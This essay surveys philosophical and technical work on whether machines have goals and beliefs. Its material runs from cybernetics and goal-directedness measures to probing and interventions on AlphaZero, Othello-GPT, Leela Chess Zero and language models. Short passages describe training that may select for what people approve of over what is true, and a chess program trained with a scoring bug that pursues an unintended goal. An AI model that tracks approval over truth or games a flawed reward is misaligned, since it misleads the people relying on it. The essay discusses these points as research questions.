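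In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a language model's internal states can represent the world, even though it learns from text. They draw on theories like Dretske's and Millikan's, on which a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and a process of selection or learning favoured it for doing so. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that engineers often train a model further on people's judgements of its answers. If those judgements favour true answers, this training can select states for carrying information about the world. They think the initial training on text may do this too in some limited areas.

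The frog's problem also arises when people train a machine by rewarding its answers. They can reward only the answers that *seem* true to them, so perhaps training selects for states that track what people will approve of rather than what is true. Truth and approval usually go together, as flies and small dark moving things do for the frog, so the theory needs a way to determine which of them the state is about.

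A designer's purpose and a machine's training history can give different answers about what the machine's goal is. Suppose a chess program is trained on games scored by code with a bug, which records stalemate, a draw, as a win for the side that brings it about. The trained program plays for stalemate whenever checkmate looks difficult. If its goal comes from its designers, it is trying to win and doing it badly, but if its goal comes from what the training rewarded, it is successfully pursuing a goal nobody intended, which is to reach either checkmate or stalemate.

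## Can a goal be identified from behaviour without asking the designer?

By watching a few hundred games played by the chess program with the stalemate bug, someone who had never spoken to its designers could explain what it is trying to do better than they could. So behaviour can sometimes reveal a goal that a machine's designers don't know about. Researchers have tried to turn this idea into a definition and, more recently, a measurement.

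The first well-known attempt to identify goals from behaviour came out of the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay that became central to cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

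### The torpedo and the clock

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed studying an object through its inputs and outputs, ignoring how it works inside. In the essay, an object's behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. For a torpedo that homes in on ships, the final condition is hitting one.

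Designers make every machine for some purpose, but the essay denies that every machine behaves purposefully:

| Machine | Is its behaviour purposeful? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Roulette wheel | No | Its makers want it to favour no result |
| Clock | No | Its movement is orderly but heads for no final condition |
| Gun | No | People can fire it at random |
| Target-seeking torpedo | Yes | Signals from the target steer it |

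On this view, a clock has no purpose of its own, even though the clockmaker had one in making it. The torpedo is "intrinsically" purposeful, but only in the sense that it pursues a goal as it operates. Searle uses the word in a much stronger sense.

What distinguishes the torpedo is negative feedback, in which the distance from the goal controls what the machine does next. Suppose that a torpedo is pointing 20 degrees away from a ship, and that once a second it turns back by some fraction k of its error. Each error is then (1 − k) times the one before:

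| k | Error in degrees, second by second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | It never corrects its course |
| 0.5 | 20, 10, 5, 2.5 | It closes in on the ship |
| 2.5 | 20, −30, 45, −67.5 | It overshoots further each time |

Rosenblueth and colleagues were struck by the last kind of failure. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, can sit still, but when they lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum mainly controls the feedback in purposeful movements. This was a guess about the inside of the body, based on comparing behaviour.

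Not all purposeful behaviour involves continuous correction. A snake may strike at a frog so fast that no new information about the frog can affect the strike. Other behaviour involves prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, and someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the path of the stone as well.

Shannon's chess program resembles the cat in working out what its opponent might do next. It also gets some feedback by examining the new position after each reply. But nothing in the program measures its distance from checkmate the way the torpedo measures its angle from the ship. The checkmate also might never happen, unlike the ship, which already exists while the torpedo is steering.

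### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought goals of this kind were a serious problem for the definition. He published his criticism in *Philosophy of Science* in 1950. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, who had co-written the essay, replied in the same issue, which also included Taylor's rejoinder.

Taylor argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that a goal can't always be an object to which behaviour stands in some relation, because people pursue things that don't exist. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had noticed this difficulty in 1918. Someone hunting for a pin need not be hunting for any particular pin, and can keep looking when there is none in the room, in which case no signals from a pin are guiding the search.

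People and machines also fail to reach goals that do exist. If the torpedo runs out of fuel and sinks into the mud, its final condition is lying in the mud. An observer who has seen only this run can't tell from its final condition that the torpedo was aiming at the ship. To say that it was, she needs a reason for choosing the ship over the mud as its goal, and the obvious reason is that she knows what torpedoes are for.

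The definition also seems too broad. A roulette wheel weighted to always stop at the same number reaches a definite final condition, so it apparently counts as purposeful. So does a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Day. Taylor pointed out that the essay defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, so a motionless object "behaves" whenever other things move around it.

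Replying to Taylor's objections in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener insisted that an observer should be able to recognize purpose from the act itself, without speculating about the structure of whatever performs it. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if a mechanism were steering instead of a human.

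They accepted that the weighted roulette wheel is purposeful, and revised their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, with the wheel and the compass needle as examples. That is consistent, but it makes the word "purposeful" much less interesting. If a compass needle has a purpose, learning that a chess machine has one too tells us very little about the machine.

In his rejoinder, Taylor explained purposeful behaviour in terms of the agent's desires and beliefs, and allowed that some of these could be tacit. A man whose chair collapses believed, in a broad sense, that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. This easily accounts for the missing pin, since one can want a pin that isn't there. But it doesn't help with the chess machine, because we wanted to know whether its behaviour could show that it had desires.

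A better answer to the problem of missed goals is to ask what the torpedo *would* have done if the ship had turned, or if the torpedo had started somewhere else. If it would have steered towards the ship in most of those cases, aiming at the ship explains its behaviour even when it missed. The clock that stopped at New Year fails this test, because it would have stopped on some other day if its spring had been slightly weaker.

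The compass needle passes this test, though, since it turns north from almost any starting position. Bedau, in *Goal-Directed Systems and the Good* (1992), contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest, and says we can readily tell which is goal-directed. Yet the pendulum comes to rest at the same place after any push. According to Wimsatt, in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, critics such as Taylor mainly objected to the assumption that one can treat a system as a black box. The later definitions mostly keep this assumption and try to exclude the pendulum in other ways.

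### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

One way to exclude the pendulum is to note that we can predict its motion without attributing a goal to it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a system either as a *device*, by a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, or as an *agent*, by the function it optimises. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description given the system's behaviour. They illustrate the method with an object moving around a simple grid, but a simpler case shows how the comparison works.

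Suppose an object moves through a maze with 100 junctions, each with four exits. An agent description names one junction as the goal and predicts that the object takes the exit leading there 90 per cent of the time. Among agent descriptions, all 100 goals start equally likely. Among device descriptions, half the probability goes to four simple rules, such as "always turn left", and the other half is spread equally over all possible tables that list a move for every junction.

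We then watch the object make ten moves at ten different junctions:

| What the object does | Probability if it is an agent | Probability if it is a device | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns various ways, always along the route to one junction | 0.9^10 ÷ 100 ≈ 0.0035 | ½ × (¼)^10 ≈ 0.0000005 | Agent, by about 7,300 to 1 |
| Turns left every time, which also leads to one junction | 0.9^10 ÷ 100 ≈ 0.0035 | ½ × ¼ = 0.125 | Device, by about 36 to 1 |

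The object reaches a junction in both cases, but in the second, the rule "always turn left" predicts every move, so attributing a goal adds nothing to the prediction. Similarly, a short equation gives the pendulum's position at every moment, while we can't even work out how long a swing takes from "it wants to hang straight down".

Knowing exactly how a machine works doesn't always favour the device description on this test. Under Shannon's formula, the chess machine takes the move with the highest score after the opponent's best reply. This rule fully describes how the machine chooses, and it also describes something that the machine optimises.

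The test's result depends on the list of goals and the starting probabilities. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this when they call their definition of agency relative and the resulting probability subjective. Still, only a very strong initial preference for devices would overturn odds of 7,300 to 1, and another ten moves of the same kind would raise those odds much further.

### Changing what an action does

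An experimenter can test whether a system is pursuing a goal or merely has habits that happen to suit the situation by changing the consequences of its actions. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. They use this definition to derive a procedure for finding the agents in experimental data. They developed it because researchers often assume which parts of a causal diagram are agents, and a wrong assumption can spoil a safety analysis.

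The compass needle fails this test. If pointing north set off an explosion that destroyed the compass, the needle would point north anyway.

We can try it on three chess machines by changing the rules so that nobody can capture a queen. In the earlier position, move A won a knight but lost the queen. The queen is now safe, so move A is worth 3 points, compared with 1 for move B.

| Machine | Under the normal rules | Under the new rule |
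|---|---|---|
| Shannon's program, with its list of legal moves updated | Plays B | Plays A |
| A machine that looks up a stored move for every position | Plays B | Plays B until someone rewrites the list |
| A self-taught program that has finished training | Plays B | Probably plays B, unless it trains again under the new rule |

This separates Shannon's program from a lookup machine that plays exactly the same moves in ordinary chess, something predicting those moves could never do.

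It also raises a difficulty about what counts as the system. If an official changes the rule and nobody updates Shannon's program, the program goes on playing B. That alone doesn't show it lacks a goal, since a person who hadn't heard about the new rule would play B too. But someone has to decide which ways of giving a machine the new rule are fair. Updating the program's list of legal moves seems fair, while rewriting the lookup machine's answers one by one amounts to making a new machine.

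Suppose that a mechanic connects the torpedo's rudder backwards, so that every attempt to turn towards the ship turns it away. In the earlier model, k changes from 0.5 to −0.5, and the error grows from 20 degrees to 30 and then 45. The torpedo keeps making the same corrections, so by itself it seems not to be an agent in this sense, although it was the essay's best example of a purposeful machine. The whole system does adapt if we include the engineers who would notice the problem and reconnect the rudder, but then we are relying on the designers again.

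For a self-taught program, training can play the role that engineers play for the torpedo. If the rule about queens had been different from the start, the same training would have produced a program that played A. The program and its training together adapt to the consequences of the program's moves, even if the finished program never changes.

### A score for goal-directedness

These tests classify a system as an agent or a device, or give a probability for each. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues proposed a graded measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). The basic idea is that a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal helps predict its behaviour.

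The calculation begins with a *utility function*, which gives a number to each outcome according to how well it meets the goal. The system doesn't have to pursue the goal perfectly, so the next step is to describe how players at every level of competence would choose. For each average utility that a player could achieve, the measure uses the most random way of choosing that achieves it. For example, if one option out of three is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, then a player who averages 0.8 picks the good option with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Any other split between the two bad options would assume something extra about the player. (This is the *principle of maximum entropy*.)

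Finally, the measure takes whichever of these imaginary players best predicts the system, and compares its accuracy with that of a uniform guess. For a single choice among n options, if q(a) is the probability that the imaginary player picks option a, the score is

max over q of the average of [ ln q(a) − ln(1/n) ],

where the average covers the options that the system actually picks. The unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits.

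Take a system that picks the better of two options 90 per cent of the time. Different imaginary players predict it with different success:

| Imaginary player's chance of picking the better option | Gain over a uniform guess, in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.22 |

The player at 0.9 does best, with a score of 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + ln 2 ≈ 0.37. The player at 0.99 does worse because it gives the system's mistakes a probability of only 0.01. A system that flips a coin scores 0, and one that always picks the better option scores ln 2, or about 0.69.

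The imaginary players include ones who do worse than chance, so a system that picks the *worse* option 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.37. This makes sense because reliably losing takes as much direction as reliably winning, but anyone who reports the score should also say which option the system favoured. The maximum score also rises with the number of options. A chess machine that always played the best of 30 legal moves would score ln 30, or about 3.4 nats a move, so its score shouldn't be compared directly with one from a two-option test.

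The situations have to vary, too. A system that always presses the left button looks perfectly goal-directed if the reward is always on the left. If the experimenters put the reward on the right in half of the trials, its score falls to 0.

The same method can help to choose between candidate goals. Suppose that in one position the machine can keep its queen or lose her for a knight, and in another it can keep her or sacrifice her to win more material a few moves later. It keeps her in the first position and sacrifices her in the second. We can give each option 1 if it suits the candidate goal and 0 if it doesn't:

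| Candidate goal | First position | Second position | Score per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the queen | Fits | Doesn't fit | 0 |
| Win material | Fits | Fits | 0.69 |

The first position alone would have given both candidates 0.69. Two positions are far too few to establish anything in practice, but they show why an observer should look for cases where the candidates disagree. Testing the program with the stalemate bug in this way would favour "reach checkmate or stalemate" over "reach checkmate", whatever its designers intended.

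### Testing language models

These ideas apply naturally to language models, because people give them goals in plain words and can easily see whether the models achieve them. It is harder to tell why a model fails. It may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it, just as the chess machine could lose its queen because it missed the danger or because it did not value the piece.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues tried to separate a model's abilities from its goal-directedness, which they define as how far it uses those abilities towards the goal it has been given. They use smaller tasks to measure what a model can do, and larger ones that require it to combine those abilities by gathering information, making an effort and carrying out a plan.

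Suppose we ask a model to find the cheapest of ten flights. Separate tests show that it can look up a price and tell which of two prices is lower. If it used these abilities fully, it would save £100 compared with picking a flight at random. Instead, it checks three flights and stops, saving £60 on average. Its goal-directedness could be scored as 60 ÷ 100 = 0.6. A weaker model that often misread prices might save at most £50. If it did save £50, it would score 1 and so be more goal-directed by this measure, despite finding more expensive flights.

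The researchers ran four main tasks on models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, meaning they performed worse than their abilities allowed. Their scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the companies have since replaced them, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

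*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a test that varies a language-model agent's surroundings more systematically. The researchers first checked the agent's abilities. They then changed its environment in ways that should not affect the difficulty, much as rotating a maze leaves the route just as long. They also added cues that looked like goals but were irrelevant to the task, and tasks in which the agent had to achieve one thing to achieve another.

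The agent handled the intermediate goals and the changes that didn't affect difficulty. It did worse on harder tasks, and the irrelevant cues affected it. Its successes are what one would expect if it were pursuing the goal it had been given rather than repeating memorized moves. The effect of the cues counts against the simplest version of that explanation. An agent that sometimes pursues things resembling its goal may have a slightly different goal from the one it was given, or it may have the right goal and mistake other things for it. Behaviour alone often doesn't show which is true, and the researchers also looked for information about the goal in the model's internal activity.

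In both studies, the experimenters chose the candidate goal. A low score therefore shows that a model didn't fully pursue that goal, but it may have had a different one. The model that stopped after three flights might be well described as trying to give an acceptable answer quickly. To find out, the researchers would have to include that goal as another candidate and create cases in which a model couldn't both answer quickly and find a cheap flight.

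### How much of the observer remains?

Before calculating a score, an investigator has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which situations to test, and which goals to consider. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* makes the last decision easier by letting the investigator search a whole class of utility functions, or those that depend on a chosen set of variables, but someone still has to choose the class or the variables.

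If the class of goals is too broad, the score is meaningless. A machine that plays from a fixed list of random moves perfectly achieves the goal of "playing exactly the moves on the list", so it gets the highest possible score if that goal is allowed. We can exclude this goal by considering only goals about results, such as material or checkmate, and by testing the machine on positions that we didn't use to find the goal. Both rules are reasonable, but we can't derive them from the behaviour itself.

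The behaviour of a simple machine also fits more descriptions of its goal than the behaviour of a complicated one. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* describes Dennett's point that a thermostat's control mechanism, attached to different equipment, could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its switching on and off therefore doesn't establish that its goal is a temperature. A machine that has several ways to detect temperature, and can see the room and its occupants, is much harder to attach to something else without reorganizing it, so far fewer descriptions of its goal fit its behaviour.

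*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues from the remaining choices that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong if "objectively" means that the result doesn't depend on the measurer's opinions. Once she has fixed the system, the situations and the candidate goals, she can't choose the machine's score. If she expected "keep the queen" to score higher than "win material", she would find out that she was wrong. But the conclusion is correct if it means that the machine has no score independent of those choices.

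McCarthy's rule that a machine has a belief if it has it under every reasonably good account suggests a way to test how much a goal attribution depends on the observer. We can vary the observer's choices and see whether the answer changes. "Shannon's program tries to win material" would hold under most reasonable choices of positions and rival goals, so it depends very little on the observer. "The language model wanted to find the cheapest flight" depends on the observer a good deal more, because it might not hold if we added a single rival goal.

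An observer can test the designer's account of what the machine is for as one more hypothesis about its goal, though the designer knows things that are hard to learn from outside. An observer might need hundreds of games to find the stalemate bug, but a programmer who read the scoring code could notice it in a minute.

Even unlimited testing of this kind would miss the difference between Shannon's program and a lookup machine that makes the same moves. The score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* depends only on what a system does in each situation, so the two get the same score for every candidate goal. Kenton and colleagues' definition can tell them apart, but only if someone changes what their moves lead to and allows the change to reach the machine. For Shannon's program, that meant opening it up and altering its list of legal moves.

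## Do beliefs have to be stored inside the machine, and what has been found inside trained networks?

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticize a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." He reports the remark in "A Cure for the Common Code", a review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* that he reprinted in *Brainstorms*. The description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the program's queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

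Dennett doesn't explain where the habit of bringing the queen out early came from, but Shannon's fuller formula, which adds a tenth of a point for each available move, shows how such a habit could arise. Suppose each side has moved the pawn in front of its king two squares. White's queen has 4 possible moves from her starting square. On h5 she would have 13, which adds 0.9 to the score. Bringing out the knight beside the king to its usual square lowers the score slightly, because the knight blocks the queen. A program that looks only a few moves ahead won't detect that the opponent's pieces can later chase the queen, so it may bring her out early in game after game, although nobody wrote a rule telling it to.

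### Fodor's stored sentences

Fodor held that beliefs are stored representations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998), this means that someone who believes a proposition has an inner symbol that means that proposition and plays a certain role in her mind. Philosophers sometimes say the symbol is in her "belief box". If a chess player had the inner sentence "my queen is safe" in her "desire box" instead, it would be a desire, and it would lead her to protect the queen rather than leave it where it is.

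One argument for this view is that people who can think one thought can also think closely related ones. Anybody who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. By contrast, a tourist who has memorized the Turkish for "I'd like a cup of coffee" from a phrase book may be unable to say anything else in Turkish. If thoughts, like sentences, consist of parts that people can rearrange, that would explain why anybody who can think the first thought about John can also think the second.

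Dennett's chess program looks like a counterexample because it seems to act on a belief that it doesn't store. Fodor replied in "The Persistence of the Attitudes" that whether a machine has to store a rule depends on whether consulting the rule is one of the steps it carries out. He granted for the sake of argument that the program has thoughts, but assumed that it never consults the rule "get the queen out early", so that thought never occurs in it. The program does carry out computations on board positions, so he concluded that it must represent those explicitly. He added that planets move according to Kepler's law without representing it.

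On Fodor's view, the designer's remark describes a real regularity in the program's play, but not a thought that causes its moves. The program's record of the board is a better candidate for a belief.

### Beliefs that nobody has stored

Fodor's view has more trouble with ordinary human beliefs. Dennett points out that his readers already believed that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, though the idea had probably never occurred to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of believing that 13,652 divided by 4 is 3,413. People can't plausibly store all such beliefs separately, since there is no end to them.

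Fodor's defenders answer that these beliefs follow from stored ones. But if every consequence of a stored belief counted, anyone who knew the rules of chess would already believe the right answer to every chess problem. Only the easy consequences can count, presumably those the person would readily accept if they came up. So whether she has these beliefs, at least, depends on what she would do.

On the dispositional view, all beliefs are dispositions to act, speak and reason in certain ways, whatever is inside the believer. Dennett, who associates the idea with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, explains it by imagining someone who thinks his bank statement describes actual money moving between labelled boxes in a vault. When this man hears that he is overdrawn, he comes up with a theory of anti-dollars. He mistakenly looks for an object that is the overdraft, when being overdrawn is a fact about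 the state of his account.

Similarly, the chess program's belief that it should get its queen out early could consist in what it would do in a wide range of openings. Dennett describes any program as specifying a very complicated disposition, in which some conditions dispose the machine to respond in a certain way to further conditions, and so on until it produces an output.

Fodor objected that no particular behaviour goes with a belief. For enough money, he would stand on his head if and only if somebody said "chair", but that has nothing to do with what he knows about the word's meaning. Dennett agrees that nobody could usefully list the dispositions one at a time. He also thinks the inside matters, since a brain as uniform as jelly could not produce thought. But he says it is an empirical question whether inner structures match the reasoning that people attribute to a system.

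In *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988), Dennett recommends trying Fodor's bold hypothesis anyway, and compares it to the early theory of genes. Biologists learned a great deal by treating genes as simple units located in pieces of DNA, even where the real mechanism turned out to be messier. Similarly, researchers who study neural networks guess that a network represents some fact in a simple way, and then look for that representation.

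### How to look inside a network

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called *activations*. Each layer computes a new list from the one before. Training sets the weights, often millions of them, that determine how each list is computed, so no one can learn from the source code whether some of the activations record that a queen is under attack.

A *probe* is a simple model that researchers train to read a fact from a network's activations. They record the activations for thousands of positions and label each position according to whether the queen is under attack. They train the probe on some of the positions and test it on the others. A *linear* probe can only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. For instance, if a layer had two activations, a₁ and a₂, the probe might learn the score 2a₁ − a₂, where a positive score means the queen is under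 attack. Activations of (3, 1) would give a score of 5.

If the probe succeeds, information about the queen is present in that layer, but the network may not be using it. An engineer may be able to tell how hard a chess program is working from the noise of the computer's fan, but the program doesn't use the noise to choose its moves.

To test whether the network uses the information, researchers perform an *intervention*, in which they change the activations partway through the computation, keep the input the same, and let the later layers continue from the new numbers. In the small example, changing (3, 1) to (−1, 3) changes the score from 5 to −5. If the network then stops defending its queen, something in those numbers was affecting its choice. Lowering Shannon's stored value for the queen is the same kind of experiment, except that here researchers first have to find what to change.

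### Human concepts in AlphaZero

The program AlphaZero taught itself chess without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested whether its network had nevertheless come to represent concepts that human players use.

Their concepts ranged from simple ones, such as whether there is a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can block or capture on its way to the far end), to mobility, king safety and overall evaluation of the position. Hand-written chess engines already contained formulas for many of these, so a computer could label the positions automatically. The researchers trained linear probes for each concept at every block of the network and at many stages of its training.

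The probes predicted many of the concepts well. This alone is weak evidence, because the network's input includes the whole board, which determines the facts about a position. But the probes predicted many concepts more accurately from the network's later activations than from its input, so the network had apparently partly computed them. Many concepts emerged at about the same point early in training, when the network's choice of moves was changing rapidly. A second training run gave very similar results. The match with human concepts was usually incomplete, though, and McGrath and colleagues say their probes measure correlation, not causation.

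They also tried to predict the network's evaluation of positions from human concepts. Early in training, piece counts were the main predictor, and king safety and mobility became important only later. When they used piece counts alone, the best-fitting weights ended up close to the values in chess books, such as 9 for a queen. But these weights summarize the evaluations the network produces, much as the designer's remark summarized how the rival program played, and they don't show that the network stores those values.

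### A board that nobody gave the network

In a study of the board game Othello, the researchers didn't give the network a board. The game's two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 grid. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from a list of the moves so far. The lists contained only the names of squares, without the rules or any description of the board. After training on about 20 million randomly generated games, the model predicted an illegal move about once in 10,000 attempts.

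*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) retells a story that illustrates the puzzle. You play Othello near a window, calling out your moves, and a crow outside begins to call out moves that are nearly always legal. It may have noticed which sounds tend to follow which, but then you find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid on the windowsill, showing the exact state of your game.

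Li and colleagues used probes to look for a representation of the board in the network's activations. Linear probes were wrong about more than 20 per cent of the squares. A non-linear probe, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, was wrong about fewer than 2 per cent. This left some doubt about whether the network itself represented the board, because the list of moves determines the board, and a sufficiently powerful probe could compute the board from any complete record of the moves.

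The interventions tested whether the network relied on the activations from which the probe decoded the board. Suppose Black is to move, with a black disc on C4, a white disc on D4 and nothing on E4. Black can play E4, trapping the disc on D4. The researchers would change the activations until the probe's output for D4 changed from white to black. If the network relied on those activations, it should stop predicting E4, unless another line of discs makes the move legal.

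The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. They differed from the legal moves on that board by about 2.7 squares on average before the intervention and about 0.1 afterwards. The method worked even for boards that could never occur in a game, so the network can't have been copying a game it had memorized. Random damage to a network might also change its predictions, but it is very unlikely to produce the right moves for one particular board.

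### Black and white, or mine and yours?

Linear probes had done badly because researchers had trained them to classify discs as black or white. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT instead records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. They trained linear probes on 3.5 million games to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and tested them on 1,000 others. In the later layers, the probes classified more than 99 per cent of squares correctly.

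A little algebra explains why the labels make such a difference. Let m be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Then the colours work out like this:

| Whose turn? | t | m | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black's | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Black's | +1 | −1 | White |
| White's | −1 | +1 | White |
| White's | −1 | −1 | Black |

A linear probe for colour would compute w₁m + w₂t + b and output "black" if the result was positive and "white" if it was negative. The results for the two black rows add up to 2b, and so do the results for the two white rows. No choice of weights can work, because b would have to be positive for the black rows and negative for the white rows. A non-linear probe can multiply m by t, which gives the colour every time.

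Researchers could also use the same linear directions to intervene on the board representation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes these experiments to show that the representation helps determine the model's predictions.

In 2024 Adam Karvonen found similar results for chess. He trained a language model to predict the next character in written records of real games. Using linear probes, he could read the positions of the pieces from the model's activations, and when he edited the activations to represent a different board, the model changed its moves to suit that board. The model had also learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps predict their next moves. Karvonen could make it win more often by adding the activation pattern for "strong player".

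Other findings make the Othello result look more modest. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeded even on an Othello-GPT with only one layer, so a successful probe needn't mean that a network has an elaborate model of the game. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, tested what networks do when they learn a new task. If an Othello network relies on a model of the board, a little extra training on some feature of the board should lead it to treat different boards differently. They found that networks often treated two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. A network trained to draw the board sometimes drew a wrong board on which the same moves were legal as on the real one.

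This is consistent with the interventions, which tested whether the network used board information to predict legal moves. But it suggests that the information may be useful for little else. A person who believed there was a black disc on D4 could also count the black discs or describe the board to a friend.

### Looking ahead without a search program

Leela Chess Zero is a strong open-source chess engine that trains in much the same way as AlphaZero. Like Shannon's machine, it has a search program, but part of its network can choose a move by itself after one pass through its 15 layers. Researchers therefore wondered whether training had taught the network to look ahead or just to recognize good-looking moves.

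Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied this part of Leela, which has about 109 million parameters. It handles each of the 64 squares separately, so an experimenter can change the activations for one square at a time. The researchers used chess puzzles in which the best first move makes sense only because of what the player can do next.

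Their main intervention was *activation patching*. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different solution. Then they ran it on the original again, replacing the activations for one square with those from the altered version. In many puzzles, replacing the activations for the square where the player's second move would land greatly reduced the network's preference for the right first move. There would be no particular reason for that square to matter if the network evaluated only the current position.

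They also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe could predict the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy in puzzles where the network found a single best line of play. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead in certain positions.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) later found signs that the same network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

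*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that the network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead. In some puzzles, the middle layers favour the correct move, but the later layers switch to another, often safer one. If so, finding that a network has worked out the correct move isn't enough to predict what it will play. We might say that the network saw the correct move and didn't trust it, but we would need separate evidence for "trust". The opponent in Dennett's example could not have learned from watching the moves that the network had found the correct one, since a network that never found it would also have failed to play it.

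### When is an internal state a belief?

A probe can find information inside a trained network, but most information isn't belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards that a state inside a language model should meet before researchers call it belief-like. They leave open exactly how well the state has to meet each standard.

They worked on language models, but their standards also apply to the Othello network:

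| Standard | What it requires | The state of an Othello square |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is usually right where the model is in a position to know | Does well |
| Coherence | The states fit together logically | Hard to say, because the probe can give each square only one label |
| Uniformity | The model represents truth in the same way across different subjects | The code works across the board, but the only subject is Othello |
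| Use | The state affects what the model does | Does well, judging by the interventions |

The entry for coherence shows how easily a probe can supply something the network lacks. A probe that gives each square exactly one of the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" can never label a disc both mine and yours, even if the network's activations are inconsistent.

High accuracy alone can also be misleading. In an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true. The probes did well on statements like those used in training, but often failed when the experimenters inserted the word "not". Someone who believes that Paris is in France should reject the statement that Paris is not in France. A probe that gives both statements the same label is probably detecting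 some other feature that the true statements in its training set shared.

Another possibility is that a state tracks what people usually say. This usually matches the truth, so researchers need to include common misconceptions in their tests, where the two differ.

Chalmers proposes going beyond tests of individual beliefs to *thought logging*, a running record of all of a system's relevant attitudes. For a chess network, an entry might read "believes with 95 per cent confidence that the bishop is attacking the queen" or "wants to exchange rooks".

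Current methods are some way from this. A probe can detect only facts that researchers have thought to test for. A *sparse auto-encoder* breaks a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and researchers then try to work out what each one stands for. This doesn't require a list of concepts in advance, but it tends to find concepts rather than whole propositions. If the features for "bishop", "queen" and "attack" are all active, we still don't know which piece is attacking the other. Researchers can also read the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, but the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

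Finding a complete proposition in a network doesn't establish that the network has an attitude toward it, such as belief or desire. The probe in Leela identified the square where the player's second move would land, but its output would be the same whether the network was predicting that move, planning it or only considering it. To tell which, researchers would have to find out what the rest of the network does with the information. Fodor's belief box and desire box are likewise only names for two ways of using a stored sentence.

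The dispute about language models is partly about how far results from games carry over. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* treats Othello-GPT as a compelling example of a model that updates its representation of a changing situation. But an Othello board has only 64 squares, each in one of three states, and the moves determine all of them. Nobody has a comparable list of everything a language model ought to represent when it answers questions about medicine or history. Its answers might depend on a general record of what is true, or on many separate pieces of information that are rarely combined. Someone can therefore accept all the findings from games and still doubt that a language model believes what it writes.

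Searle would reject the whole approach, since he denies that training gives a machine's symbols any meaning of their own. A strict dispositionalist would say a model's beliefs depend on what it would do, so the probes have detected part of the machinery behind the beliefs, not the beliefs themselves.

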